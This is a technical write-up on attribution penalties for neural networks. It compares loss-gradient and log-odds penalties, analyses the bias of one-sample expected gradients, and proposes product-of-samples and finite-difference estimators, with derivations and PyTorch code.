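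Penalizing the gradient of the loss is a poor way to remove a shortcut that works on every training example, because the model becomes confident and correct and the penalty vanishes. If the shortcut fails on some examples and the model gets them wrong, the penalty stays strong on those. Penalizing the gradient of the summed log-probabilities has the opposite weakness, because it has no effect at the decision boundary, where a small change in the forbidden feature can flip the answer.

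A loss-gradient penalty can also fall without the model relying any less on the forbidden feature. Suppose the logit difference m is 2 and its derivative with respect to the forbidden feature is 1. The squared loss gradient is then 0.0142. Doubling both logits doubles the derivative to 2, but it also raises the probability of the correct label from 0.88 to 0.98, and the squared loss gradient falls by 91%, to 0.0013. The squared gradient of the logit difference rises from 1 to 4, and that of the summed log-probabilities from 0.58 to 3.7. In a two-class model, scaling up the logits reduces the loss gradient whenever the probability of the correct label is above about 0.78. Scaling up also reduces the task loss, so nothing in the objective counteracts it.

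### More than two classes

With K classes, let c be the correct one, $z_k$ the logits and $p_k$ the probabilities. The loss gradient is

$$\nabla\ell = -(1-p_c)\,\nabla\Big[z_c-\log\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the log-odds of the correct class, which with two classes is just the logit difference. The factor of 0.0001 at 99% confidence therefore applies with any number of classes. For the sum of log-probabilities,

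$$\nabla\sum_k\log p_k=\sum_k(1-Kp_k)\,\nabla z_k.$$

Ross and colleagues penalize the input gradient of the log-probabilities summed over all classes. With ten classes, if the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 and the other nine equal probabilities, this gradient is 890 times as long as the loss gradient, so the squared penalty is about 790,000 times as large. Reimplementing their method with the loss gradient but keeping their usual λ of 1,000 therefore tests a far weaker penalty once the model fits the data.

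The formula can also fail to penalize a forbidden feature when two classes tie. If two of the ten classes each have a probability of 0.5, their logit gradients both get a weight of −4. A forbidden feature that raises one of these logits and lowers the other by the same amount then has no effect on the penalty, even though it decides which class the model predicts.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) notes that penalizing the input gradient of only the predicted class's log-probability, across all features, recovers Drucker and Le Cun's method. With cross-entropy, the two penalties match exactly only when the prediction is correct. If a two-class model gives 99% to the wrong class, the gradient of the difference between the logits is multiplied by 0.01 for the predicted class's log-probability and by 0.99 for the loss.

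### Small loss gradients in practice

An experiment on adversarial attacks shows that a small loss gradient can be misleading. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier network. Distillation divides all logits by a temperature, here 50, during training. Removing the division afterwards makes the logits 50 times larger, so the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1.

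On two of three image datasets, the distilled networks' loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. An attack that follows the loss gradient therefore left the images unchanged. This made the networks look robust, even though images altered to fool other networks fooled them too. A targeted attack, which follows the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong label, also worked, because the factor p − y is close to 1 in size for a wrong label and close to zero for the correct one.

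### Vanishing at an exact fit

In a linear model with squared loss, the problem is easy to see. Fel and colleagues consider a score s = w·z + b, where z is a vector of fixed activations and v is the direction of the forbidden concept. With the loss ½(s − y)², the loss gradient along v is (s − y)(w·v). Since w·v is the same for every example, the average squared gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-y)^2\right](w\cdot v)^2 = 2R(w)\,(w\cdot v)^2,$$

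where R is the average loss. Fel and colleagues leave out the 2, which λ can absorb. The penalty is the product of the model's error and its squared reliance on the concept, so it is zero at any exact fit, including one that uses only the forbidden concept.

For example, suppose an intended feature and a forbidden one always have the same value, +1 or −1, and the label equals that value. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data exactly. A penalty on the score's gradient, w₂², singles out w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, but the loss-gradient penalty is zero for all of these solutions.

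The loss-gradient penalty still affects which solution training reaches. Starting from zero, gradient descent without a penalty ends at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. With the penalty at λ = 10 and very small steps, it ends at about w₁ = 0.74 and w₂ = 0.26. The penalty slows the growth of w₂ while the model still makes errors, then falls to zero as the errors do. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a classifier's penalty shrinks without vanishing, but the end result can be similar.

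### Penalizing a single logit

A logit's gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident, but it isn't determined by the model's probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily while leaving the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged.

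*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to alter an image classifier. Heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball changed radically when Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an internal layer, differentiated the logits, but stayed the same when it differentiated the probabilities.

A network could satisfy an attribution penalty on the correct class's logit while still relying on a forbidden feature. Let the logits be z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₀ = −x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is the forbidden feature and is positive in class 1 and negative in class 0. The network can use two ReLU units to subtract |x₂| from both logits, which changes no prediction. Then z₁ equals x₁ wherever x₂ is positive, and z₀ equals −x₁ wherever x₂ is negative, so the correct class's logit has zero gradient with respect to x₂ on every training example. The logit difference is still 2x₁ + 2x₂.

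The PyTorch code given earlier penalizes the correct class's logit, so it has this loophole. Whether training finds the loophole in practice is a separate question, which Srinivas and Fleuret's argument doesn't settle. Closing it takes little effort, because any function added to all the logits cancels in the log-odds:

```python
true = logits.gather(1, y[:, None]).squeeze(1)
rest = logits.scatter(1, y[:, None], float("-inf")).logsumexp(1)
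score = (true - rest).sum()      # log-odds of the correct class
```

A term that adds equally to every logit also cancels in the gradients of the loss and the sum of log-probabilities, because the weights on the logit gradients add up to zero. Fel and colleagues sometimes use a preference margin, which is the difference between a language model's scores for two responses. Anything that adds equally to both scores cancels in this difference too.

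### What the loss gradient is good for

Using the loss gradient saves a little computation, as described earlier, and it can also be the right quantity to penalize. An attacker tries to fool a classifier with a tiny change to the input that raises the loss, and the loss gradient measures how quickly such a change can raise it. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared penalties on different cross-entropies and found that the ordinary loss gave the best robustness. One alternative replaced the label with equal probabilities for all classes, which makes the cross-entropy equal to Ross and colleagues' sum of log-probabilities divided by −K. A robustness penalty covers every input feature, so this result doesn't show which scalar works best for penalizing a few masked features.

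Another apparent advantage is that the loss gradient sends a signal to the biases of a ReLU network, which a logit's gradient doesn't. In Etmann's sine-curve network, the squared loss gradient had a derivative with respect to a bias that wasn't always zero. The two-class case shows what this signal does. Let G be the derivative of m with respect to the forbidden feature. In a ReLU network, a small change in a bias leaves G unchanged unless it flips a gate, so for an example with y = 1,

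$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\tfrac12(p-1)^2G^2 = -\,p(1-p)^2\,G^2\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial b}.$$

A training step on the penalty therefore changes the bias in whichever direction raises m. This makes the model more confident in the correct label, as the task loss already does, and doesn't reduce G. For the sum of log-probabilities, the corresponding derivative is

$$2(2p-1)\,p(1-p)\,G^2\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial b},$$

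which makes a confident model less confident. Neither signal indicates whether flipping a gate would reduce the dependence on the forbidden feature, so neither replaces the second derivative that ReLU lacks. This fits the failure of the ReLU version of ResNet-50 in the earlier comparison, which also penalized the loss gradient.

### Choosing the scalar and λ

For a mask penalty against a shortcut, the log-odds of the correct class is a sensible default. Its gradient has no factor that vanishes when the model is confident, and adding the same function to every logit leaves it unchanged, so such a function can't hide the model's dependence on the shortcut. This recommendation comes from the derivations above, not from a published comparison. Ross and colleagues' summed log-probabilities have better experimental support and also keep the penalty active on confident predictions. The loss gradient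 makes more sense when the goal is robustness to small changes across the whole input.

A value of λ that works for one scalar can be badly wrong for another. Suppose the logit difference has a gradient of 1 with respect to the forbidden feature throughout training, and let p be the probability of the correct label. If the loss gradient is penalized, λ = 2.8 makes the penalty equal to the cross-entropy at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the penalty is about 3% of the cross-entropy. If the gradient of the logit difference is penalized instead, λ = 0.69 makes the two equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the penalty is 69 times the cross-entropy. In a real run, the logit-difference penalty would shrink the gradient, whereas the loss-gradient penalty would have little effect by then.

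Ross and colleagues' rule of matching the sizes of the two terms depends on when the developer compares them. In their test, accuracy was highest when the terms had similar sizes at the start of training, and a tenfold mismatch made little difference. Switching from summed log-probabilities to the loss gradient changes the terms' relative size by much more than that.

For a confident prediction, the squared gradient of the summed log-probabilities also grows with the number of classes K, roughly as (K − 1)², which is 81 for ten classes and about a million for a thousand. Dividing the sum by K before differentiating keeps this factor between 0.25 and 1, so the same λ is a reasonable starting point for datasets with different numbers of classes.

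Tracking the log-odds gradient on the forbidden features during training is useful whichever scalar the penalty uses. If the penalty falls but this gradient doesn't, the model has probably become more confident without relying less on those features.

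## Expected gradients from one sample

Expected gradients average over two random quantities, a baseline from the data and a point on the line from that baseline to the input. Erion and colleagues estimate the average from k random draws per example in each training step, and for images they use a single draw. Using few draws reduces the compute the penalty needs, but it also changes which attributions the penalty constrains, because most penalties square the attribution or take its absolute value before any averaging over steps.

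### Drawing one sample

For an example x, the estimator works as follows:

1. Take another training example x′ as the baseline.
2. Draw α uniformly between 0 and 1, and form the point z = x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Run the network on z and compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to z.
4. Multiply the gradient for each feature by the difference between input and baseline.

The result for feature i is

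$$\hat\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z_i}.$$

The average of the one-sample estimate over all baselines and all values of α equals the expected-gradients attribution. With k > 1 samples, one draws a new baseline and α for each sample and averages the results.

A single draw can be far from that average. In the earlier one-ReLU example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input is 2 and the baseline is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A baseline of 2 gives an attribution of 0. A baseline of 0 gives 2 if α is below 1/2, where the slope is 1, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is therefore 2 a quarter of the time and 0 the rest. These estimates average to the correct value of 1/2, but no single draw equals it.

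Reading extra baselines from disk would slow training down, so Erion and colleagues reuse the batch. Shifting the batch by one position pairs each example with its neighbor, which serves as its baseline. Shifting it k times gives each example k different baselines, provided that k is smaller than the batch size. With k = 1, every training example serves as a baseline once per epoch. In PyTorch, for a batch of images:

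```python
def eg_sample(model, x, y, shift):
    ref = x.roll(shift, 0)                 # baselines from the same batch
    a = torch.rand(len(x), 1, 1, 1)        # one alpha per image
    z = (ref + a * (x - ref)).requires_grad_(True)
    score = log_odds(model(z), y).sum()    # correct class, as before
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(score, z, create_graph=True)
    return (x - ref) * g

phi = sum(eg_sample(model, x, y, s) for s in range(1, k + 1)) / k
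penalty = (mask * phi).pow(2).sum() / len(x)
```

Here `log_odds` stands for the correct-class log-odds from the previous section. The group's public code, suinleelab, recommends the output for the true class.

By the earlier count, training a 50-layer network with k = 1 takes 298 matrix products per example, about three times as many as ordinary training. It takes 2,089 with k = 10 (21 times as many) and 19,999 with k = 100 (202 times as many).

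### The case for k = 1

Erion and colleagues say that k = 1 is enough to regularize the attributions because the expectation averages out over many training samples. In the 2021 journal version, they expect thousands of batches to smooth out the variance.

They also measured how many draws an accurate attribution needs. On a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples, they compared attributions computed from different numbers of baselines with those computed from all 1,000. The attributions had converged well by 100 to 200 draws, so they used 200 when evaluating attributions after training. They see no conflict with using k = 1 during training, because an epoch includes tens of thousands of draws in total.

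But those draws are spread over the whole training set, and each example gets only one per epoch. In the MNIST experiment, which ran for 60 epochs, each image got 60 draws in total, each with different network parameters. No individual attribution ever becomes accurate, so the argument depends on whether the errors cancel in the parameter updates.

The task loss over the training set is an average of per-example losses, so the gradient from a random batch is correct on average, and its noise cancels over many steps. The same would hold for a penalty that was linear in the attributions. Penalties that use squares, absolute values or ratios are not linear, so the argument may not hold for them.

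### Image experiments with one sample

Erion and colleagues trained VGG-16 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with k = 1 and penalized differences between the attributions of neighboring pixels. They divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before applying the penalty, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by scaling all attributions down. They tried 20 values of λ and chose the one that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the unpenalized network's.

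Accuracy on clean test images fell from 0.93 to 0.85, but the network became much more robust to Gaussian noise in the test images. At high noise levels, it was more than twice as accurate as the unpenalized network, and also more accurate than a network with the same smoothness penalty on plain input gradients. All results are averages over five training runs.

The advantage of expected gradients over plain gradients depended on how much accuracy loss was allowed. With a limit of 1%, accuracy was 0.925, and both penalties improved robustness modestly and by similar amounts. λ was chosen using test accuracy for both, so the test images weren't completely held out, though this affects both methods equally.

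The pattern was the same on MNIST with a small convolutional network. At the looser limit, penalizing expected gradients made the network more robust than penalizing plain gradients did. At the 1% limit, the two reportedly performed similarly. Accuracy was 0.9925 without a penalty, 0.9888 with the penalty on plain gradients and 0.9836 with the penalty on expected gradients.

They also fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 on ImageNet with the smoothness penalty. Its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch, and to 67.4% after another quarter of an epoch at twice the λ. The attribution maps became clearer under expected gradients, integrated gradients and plain gradients. This is some evidence that the penalty changed the function and didn't just exploit the attribution method used to compute it.

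### Drug response with ten samples

In the second set of experiments, the model predicts how well a drug kills the cancer cells of a patient with acute myeloid leukemia, given the patient's gene expression and the identity of the drug. The data contain 30,816 measurements for 218 patients and 145 drugs. Erion and colleagues kept all measurements from a patient in the same split, so the test measures performance on new patients.

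The penalty uses a graph of known gene interactions. If $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes i and j, and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average absolute attribution of gene i, the penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2.$$

The penalty encourages the network to give related genes similar importance. A network with two hidden layers was first trained normally, then fine-tuned for five epochs, alternating between the task loss and the penalty, with k = 10.

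Over ten training runs each, the penalized network explained significantly more of the variation in drug response than the unpenalized one (p = 0.002). Three controls support the conclusion that the biological information helped. A penalty based on a randomized graph gave no significant improvement, and neither did five more epochs without the penalty. Applying the original graph penalty to plain gradients did no better than ordinary training.

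The penalized network's top genes were also enriched for 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence, because a penalty that spreads importance over related genes tends to increase the number of enriched pathways whether or not the model represents the biology more accurately.

### Mortality with a hundred samples

The third task is to predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after a medical survey. The survey covers about 13,000 people, and its 35 variables become 118 features after encoding. To simulate a shortage of data, Erion and colleagues drew 100 patients for training and 100 for validation, tested on everyone else, and repeated this 200 times. They used the Gini penalty described earlier.

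All 100 training patients fit in one batch, and each served as a baseline for every other, so k was 100. One training step took about 10,000 input gradients, which is practical only because the network and dataset are small.

Networks trained with the Gini penalty on expected gradients had a higher AUC and were sparser than networks trained with any of the established penalties, including absolute-value penalties on the weights or the input gradients (p < 0.0001 for each). The form of the penalty and the choice of attribution both mattered. A Gini penalty on plain gradients made the networks sparser but did not give a higher AUC than the standard weight penalties, and an absolute-value penalty on expected gradients did worse than the Gini penalty.

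| Task | What the penalty encourages | k | Compared with the same penalty on plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and MNIST | Similar attributions for neighboring pixels | 1 | More robust at a large loss of accuracy, similar at a small one |
| Drug response | Similar attributions for related genes | 10 | Better predictions |
| Mortality | A few important features | 100 | Better predictions and sparser |

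The evidence for k = 1 is narrower than the claim, because the two experiments where expected gradients improved accuracy on the task itself trained networks with 10 and 100 draws.

### What squaring does to the noise

Let φ be the exact attribution of one feature for one example, and σ² the variance of a single draw. The average of a squared random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

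$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\phi^2\big] = \phi^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Averaging k independent draws before squaring makes the expected penalty φ² + σ²/k. In the one-ReLU example, φ² is 1/4 but the square of a single draw averages 1, so variance accounts for three quarters of the expected single-draw penalty.

Training for longer doesn't remove the σ² term. Averaging over steps removes the penalty's random fluctuations around its expected value, but that expected value is φ² + σ². The optimizer gets an unbiased gradient of this sum, so it minimizes the sum.

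The variance has two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\operatorname{Var}_\alpha(\hat\phi_i \mid x')\big].$$

One part is large when different baselines give different integrated gradients, and the other is large when the gradient changes along the path. In both cases, positive and negative contributions can cancel in the exact attribution but not in the penalty.

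The function f(t) = 4t(1 − t) shows cancellation along a path. Between t = 0 and t = 1 it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. With baseline 0 and input 1, integrated gradients equal f(1) − f(0) = 0, so the exact squared penalty is 0. The gradient at a random point is 4 − 8t, and the one-sample penalty averages

$$\int_0^1 (4-8t)^2\,dt = \frac{16}{3} \approx 5.33.$$

An average penalty of 16/3 is as large as the penalty on a straight line rising by 2.31. A million training steps would bring the observed average closer to 16/3, not to 0.

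To see the effect on training, let the model be f(t) = at + 4ct(1 − t), where a is the slope of the line and c the height of the hump. With the same baseline and input, the expected penalty is

$$a^2 + \frac{16}{3k}\,c^2.$$

The exact penalty would be a², which leaves the hump alone. Suppose the task requires a hump of height 1, with task loss ½(c − 1)², and λ is 0.1. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = 1/(1 + 3.2/(3k)), so the hump that remains after training depends on k:

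| k | Average penalty for a hump of height 1 | Height after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Exact attribution | 0 | 1 |

### How much λ can absorb

In a linear model the extra term is harmless because it only rescales the penalty. If f(x) = wx and the feature has mean μ and variance s² in the data, the exact attribution is w(x − μ), and its square averages w²s² over the dataset. A single draw is w(x − x′), and its square averages 2w²s² because x and x′ are independent. With k draws the penalty is (1 + 1/k)w²s², so using one draw instead of the exact attribution doubles the penalty, and halving λ restores the original objective.

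Fel and colleagues derive the same constant for one of their attributions. This attribution replaces an activation's coordinate along a concept direction with that of another example and records the change in output. In a linear model, the squared penalty on this attribution is twice the coordinate's variance times the squared weight along the direction. They define their penalties as averages over the examples and the attribution's randomness, so the one-draw version is the intended objective and needs no correction.

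No single λ corrects the one-sample penalty for all curved functions. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every example can serve as a baseline, and the model has only this one feature. By completeness, the exact attribution is then the output minus its average, so the average squared attribution is the variance of the output. For the straight line f(x) = x, this variance is 1/12 and the one-sample penalty is 1/6, twice as large. For the hump, the variance is 4/45 and the one-sample penalty is 8/15, six times as large. Halving λ corrects the penalty for the line but leaves the hump's penalty three times too large. The multiple is even larger for a function that rises and falls more often.

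The exact attributions in the single-feature example also cancel across baselines. With f(x) = x, an input of 0 and baselines of −1 and 1, the integrated gradients are 1 and −1. Their average is 0, but squaring the attribution from a single sampled baseline always gives 1.

### When the extra term helps

With k = 1, the expected squared penalty can also be written as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-x'_i)^2\left(\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z_i}\right)^2\right].$$

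This is a squared input-gradient penalty like the one Ross and colleagues use, but it takes the gradient at random points on the lines between training examples instead of at the examples themselves, and it gives more weight to pairs that differ strongly in the feature. It reaches zero only if the gradient is zero at practically every point on every line between examples that differ in the feature.

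For a mask penalty against a shortcut, penalizing the variance term as well is usually better than penalizing the exact attribution alone. A model whose output rises and then falls as the forbidden feature increases still depends on that feature, even if the attribution cancels for some pair of inputs. A developer who wants no dependence at all therefore has little reason to remove the variance term.

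Penalties that compare attributions have a side effect when they use few draws. A penalty meant to give related genes similar importance, for example, also encourages the response to each gene to be a straight line. Features that work through thresholds or interactions have noisier attributions than features with steady effects, so the one-sample penalty is larger for them.

The size of the variance in a real network has to be measured. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, scored attributions for AlexNet, an early image network, by masking pixels from the least to the most positive attribution and tracking the correct class's logit. Integrated gradients with 128 steps scored 7.57 (higher is better), one-sample expected gradients 4.92, plain gradients 3.62 and random attributions 3.68. One sample therefore did better than the plain gradient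 but closed only about a third of the gap between random attributions and integrated gradients. This suggests that each draw is very noisy, although a ranking score doesn't measure σ² itself.

### Multiplying two samples

Papers on attribution penalties don't seem to discuss the variance term, but papers in other fields do and offer a remedy. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026), on correcting measured data for distortions, notes that squaring a noisy gradient adds a positive term proportional to the gradient's variance. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), on models that predict the effects of actions, the same term pushes the model toward producing too little variety, most strongly in small batches.

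Both remove it by multiplying independent estimates instead of squaring one. If $\hat\phi_a$ and $\hat\phi_b$ come from separate baselines and separate values of α, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\phi_a\hat\phi_b\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\phi_a\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\phi_b\big] = \phi^2.$$

With the function above, this takes three lines:

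```python
p1 = eg_sample(model, x, y, 1)
p2 = eg_sample(model, x, y, 2)
penalty = (mask * p1 * p2).sum() / len(x)
```

The remedy also works for penalties that pull an attribution toward a target value $u$. *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that the product of two independent errors is an unbiased estimate of the squared error, so the penalty can be $(\hat\phi_a-u)(\hat\phi_b-u)$, where $\hat\phi_a$ and $\hat\phi_b$ are independent estimates of the attribution.

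Two draws take 497 matrix products per example in a 50-layer network, compared with 298 for one. A stop-gradient can save about half of the increase. The parameter gradient of φ² is 2φ∇φ, so one draw can estimate φ and the other can estimate ∇φ. Only the second needs double backpropagation, which reduces the total to 398. The penalty becomes `2 * p1 * p2`, where the code computes `p1` without `create_graph=True`. On average, its gradient is correct, but its printed value is twice the true penalty.

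The product is noisier than the average of two draws. Its variance is 2φ²σ² + σ⁴, which for the hump, where φ is 0, gives a standard deviation equal to σ² itself:

| Estimate of the squared attribution | Average (exact value: 0) | Standard deviation | Products with 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, squared | 5.33 | 4.77 | 298 |
| Average of two draws, squared | 2.67 | 3.16 | 497 |
| Product of two draws | 0 | 5.33 | 497, or 398 with a stop-gradient |

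Erion and colleagues' averaging argument does apply here. Averaging over a batch of 256 similar examples reduces the standard deviation of the product from 5.33 to 0.33. The estimates are centered on the right value, so the remaining noise averages out over many steps.

About half of the products for the hump are negative, although a squared attribution can't be. Replacing all the negative products with zero would bring back much of the bias. In the hump example, it raises the average from 0 to 2. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* does replace negative values with zero, but those are small values that it puts down to numerical precision.

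With more than two draws, one can average the products of all distinct pairs, an estimator that statisticians call a U-statistic. An equivalent recipe is to square the average of the k draws and subtract the sample variance divided by k:

$$\widehat{\phi^2} = \Big(\frac1k\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_j\Big(\hat\phi_j-\frac1k\sum_m\hat\phi_m\Big)^2.$$

The draws must be independent. *Learning What Actions Change* warns that otherwise their covariance is added to the product and the bias returns. With shifted batches, this means drawing a new α for each shift and shuffling the data well. In the leukemia data, for example, a loader that kept each patient's measurements together would give neighboring examples nearly the same baseline.

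A developer can also share part of the randomness on purpose. If the two draws use the same baseline but different values of α, the average product is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')^2\big].$$

This penalty excludes contributions that cancel along a path but includes disagreement between baselines. It suits a developer who cares about the change in output between two real examples and not about the path between them. Sharing both the baseline and α reduces it to the one-sample penalty.

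Reducing the variance is another option. *Robust pricing and hedging via neural SDEs* (2020), which fits financial models to market prices, proves that the bias in the gradient of a squared loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{k}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\partial_\theta\hat\phi)},$$

with its symbols adapted to attributions. Anything that makes the draws less noisy therefore also reduces the bias. One way is to use α and 1 − α with the same baseline and average the two attributions before squaring. For the hump the two gradients are 4 − 8α and −(4 − 8α), so they cancel exactly. In a network, this would remove only the part of the variation along the path that is antisymmetric about its midpoint, and it does nothing about variation between baselines.

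None of these estimators restores the gate term that automatic differentiation misses in ReLU networks, because the term is missing from the derivative of each sample.

### Absolute values

The penalty on neighboring pixels uses absolute differences, and the PyTorch example in suinleelab penalizes absolute values with k = 1. The average of |φ̂| is at least |φ|, with equality only if the draws never differ in sign. For the hump, |φ̂| from one sample averages 2, while |φ| is 0.

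Taking more draws reduces the bias more slowly for the absolute-value penalty than for the squared penalty. When the exact attribution is zero and k is fairly large, the absolute-value penalty averages about 0.8σ/√k, compared with σ²/k for the squared penalty. For the hump, this gives 0.58 at k = 10 and 0.18 at k = 100. When the attribution is large relative to its noise, the estimate's sign is nearly always right and the bias is negligible, so the bias is concentrated on features whose attributions should be close to zero.

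*Learning Neural Antiderivatives* (2025) points out that multiplying two independent samples gives an unbiased gradient only for the squared loss, because only that loss has a derivative that is linear in the estimated quantity. *Differential Walk on Spheres* (2024), which estimates solutions of physical equations from random walks, reaches the same conclusion but predicts that independent samples will keep their relative advantage for other losses.

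A short derivation supports that expectation. The gradient of |φ| is sign(φ)∇φ. If one draw supplies the sign and an independent one supplies the derivative, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat\phi_a)\big]\,\nabla\phi.$$

This points in the right direction whenever a draw is more likely to have the right sign than the wrong one. It is weaker than the true gradient when the sign is uncertain, but it no longer penalizes the variance. For the hump, positive and negative signs are equally likely, so on average the penalty does not change the hump's height.

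For images, drawing a single baseline also makes the attribution map rougher. The map contains the factor x − x′, so sharp edges in the baseline image appear in it too, even if the network has the same gradient at every pixel. Averaging over many baselines blurs these edges, but with k = 1 the network can reduce their effect only by changing its gradients.

### Normalized maps and dataset averages

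Erion and colleagues divide each image's attribution map by its standard deviation, which noise also affects. If each pixel's draw has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the exact map has standard deviation S across the image, the noisy map's variance is about S² + σ². When σ is twice S, the exact pattern makes up a fifth of the variance, and the penalty mostly measures the roughness of single draws. Multiplying independent samples in the numerator alone doesn't correct the ratio, because the denominator is noisy too.

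The Gini and graph penalties use the average absolute attribution over the dataset. They take the absolute value before averaging, so the average converges to the mean of |φ̂|, which contains the bias however many examples are averaged.

With a normalized penalty, this can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose feature A has an attribution of 1 on every draw and feature B is the hump, with an exact attribution of 0. The exact averages are 1 and 0, and the Gini penalty is −1, its minimum for two features. With one draw, the averages are 1 and 2, and the penalty is −1/3. B now ranks above A, so training on the penalty raises B's importance relative to A's. At k = 100, the averages are 1 and about 0.18, and A ranks above B again.

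Dropping the absolute value would let the noise cancel, but it would also make the penalty useless. Swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of x − x′ and leaves the path unchanged. If every example serves equally often as input and baseline, and all attributions are for the same output, each pair contributes two opposite numbers, so the signed average over the dataset is exactly zero for every feature and any model.

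### Studies that varied k

Two studies compared values of k, and their results differ. In the journal version, Erion and colleagues trained models on synthetic data and penalized one of two correlated features. Expected gradients with k = 1 removed the dependence on that feature in 60% of the time plain gradients needed and 15% of the time integrated gradients needed. Values of k above 1 required more gradient computations in total.

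This test favors k = 1. Its aim was to eliminate a feature, so penalizing effects that would otherwise cancel did no harm. It also measured total computation, which gives many quick steps an advantage over a few accurate ones.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the mortality experiment, with its 200 random subsets, using different numbers of baselines. The AUC rose with the number of baselines, and expected gradients needed about 32 to match a network without bias terms, for which a single gradient gives exact integrated gradients. They credit the improvement to more accurate attributions. Inaccurate attributions could do harm, for example, by reversing a ranking, as in the Gini example.

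They tuned λ with one baseline and kept that value for larger k. Better tuning therefore can't explain the higher AUC at large k, and retuning might have increased it further. But their experiment covers only one small network and one penalty, so the figure of 32 isn't a general recommendation.

A developer can measure the variance before choosing k. About 200 draws for each of a few dozen examples give the mean and variance of each attribution, and the ratio of variance to squared mean shows how much of a one-sample squared penalty is noise. The measurement is worth repeating during training, because the ratio rises if the penalty shrinks the attributions faster than their variance.

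## Cheaper substitutes and what each one constrains

One-sample expected gradients still need double backpropagation for every example. Other substitutes avoid the second differentiation, share it among many outputs, shorten it, or restrict the network so that a single gradient gives the exact integral. Each also changes what training constrains, sometimes for the better.

### Finite differences

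The derivative of f along a direction v is roughly the change in output over a short step, divided by the step's length ε. A finite-difference penalty squares that ratio:

$$\Omega_{\text{step}} = \left(\frac{f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

Training runs the network at both points and backpropagates through each run as usual. For a direction known in advance, a 50-layer network needs 198 matrix products, as many as the exact forward-mode penalty, so the method saves no arithmetic. But it needs only first derivatives, so it works with fused attention kernels and compiled models that don't support double backpropagation.

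For any step size, the ratio is exactly the average slope along the step:

$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)}{\varepsilon} = \frac1\varepsilon\int_0^{\varepsilon} v^{\top}\nabla f(x+sv)\,ds.$$

In *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) derive the corresponding result for penalties on the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. In that case, a finite step averages the curvature along its length.

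An average slope computed from two outputs has a better derivative than one computed from sampled gradients. In the earlier example relu(x + b), with baseline 0, input 1 and b = −0.5, a thousand gradients along the path gave the correct attribution of 0.5 but a derivative of 0 with respect to b. Two outputs are enough to get both right:

```python
b = torch.tensor(-0.5, requires_grad=True)
diff = torch.relu(1 + b) - torch.relu(0 + b)    # 0.5, as before
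diff.backward()
print(b.grad)      # 1, the correct derivative
```

A ReLU network's output has no jumps, unlike its gradient, so automatic differentiation leaves nothing out. In the example where the computed weight gradient was +0.5 instead of −1, using the difference of the two outputs gives the correct value of −1.

A finite step can also detect units that are off at the input. For example, the unit f = 2 relu(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1), where x₂ is the forbidden feature, has a sum of −0.5 inside the relu at x = (1, −1). The input gradient is therefore zero, and a penalty on the exact gradient has no effect. Raising x₂ by 2 turns the unit on and changes the output from 0 to 1. The average slope over this step is 0.5, so a penalty on it has a nonzero gradient for both weights inside the unit and for the bias.

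The penalty constrains only the net change in output between the two points. The function 4t(1 − t) rises and then falls back to its starting value between t = 0 and t = 1, so a step from 0 to 1 gives a penalty of zero. Varying the step length from batch to batch makes this kind of cancellation much less likely. Contributions from different features can also cancel. If f = x₁ − x₂ and v increases both features equally, the output doesn't change, even though it depends on both.

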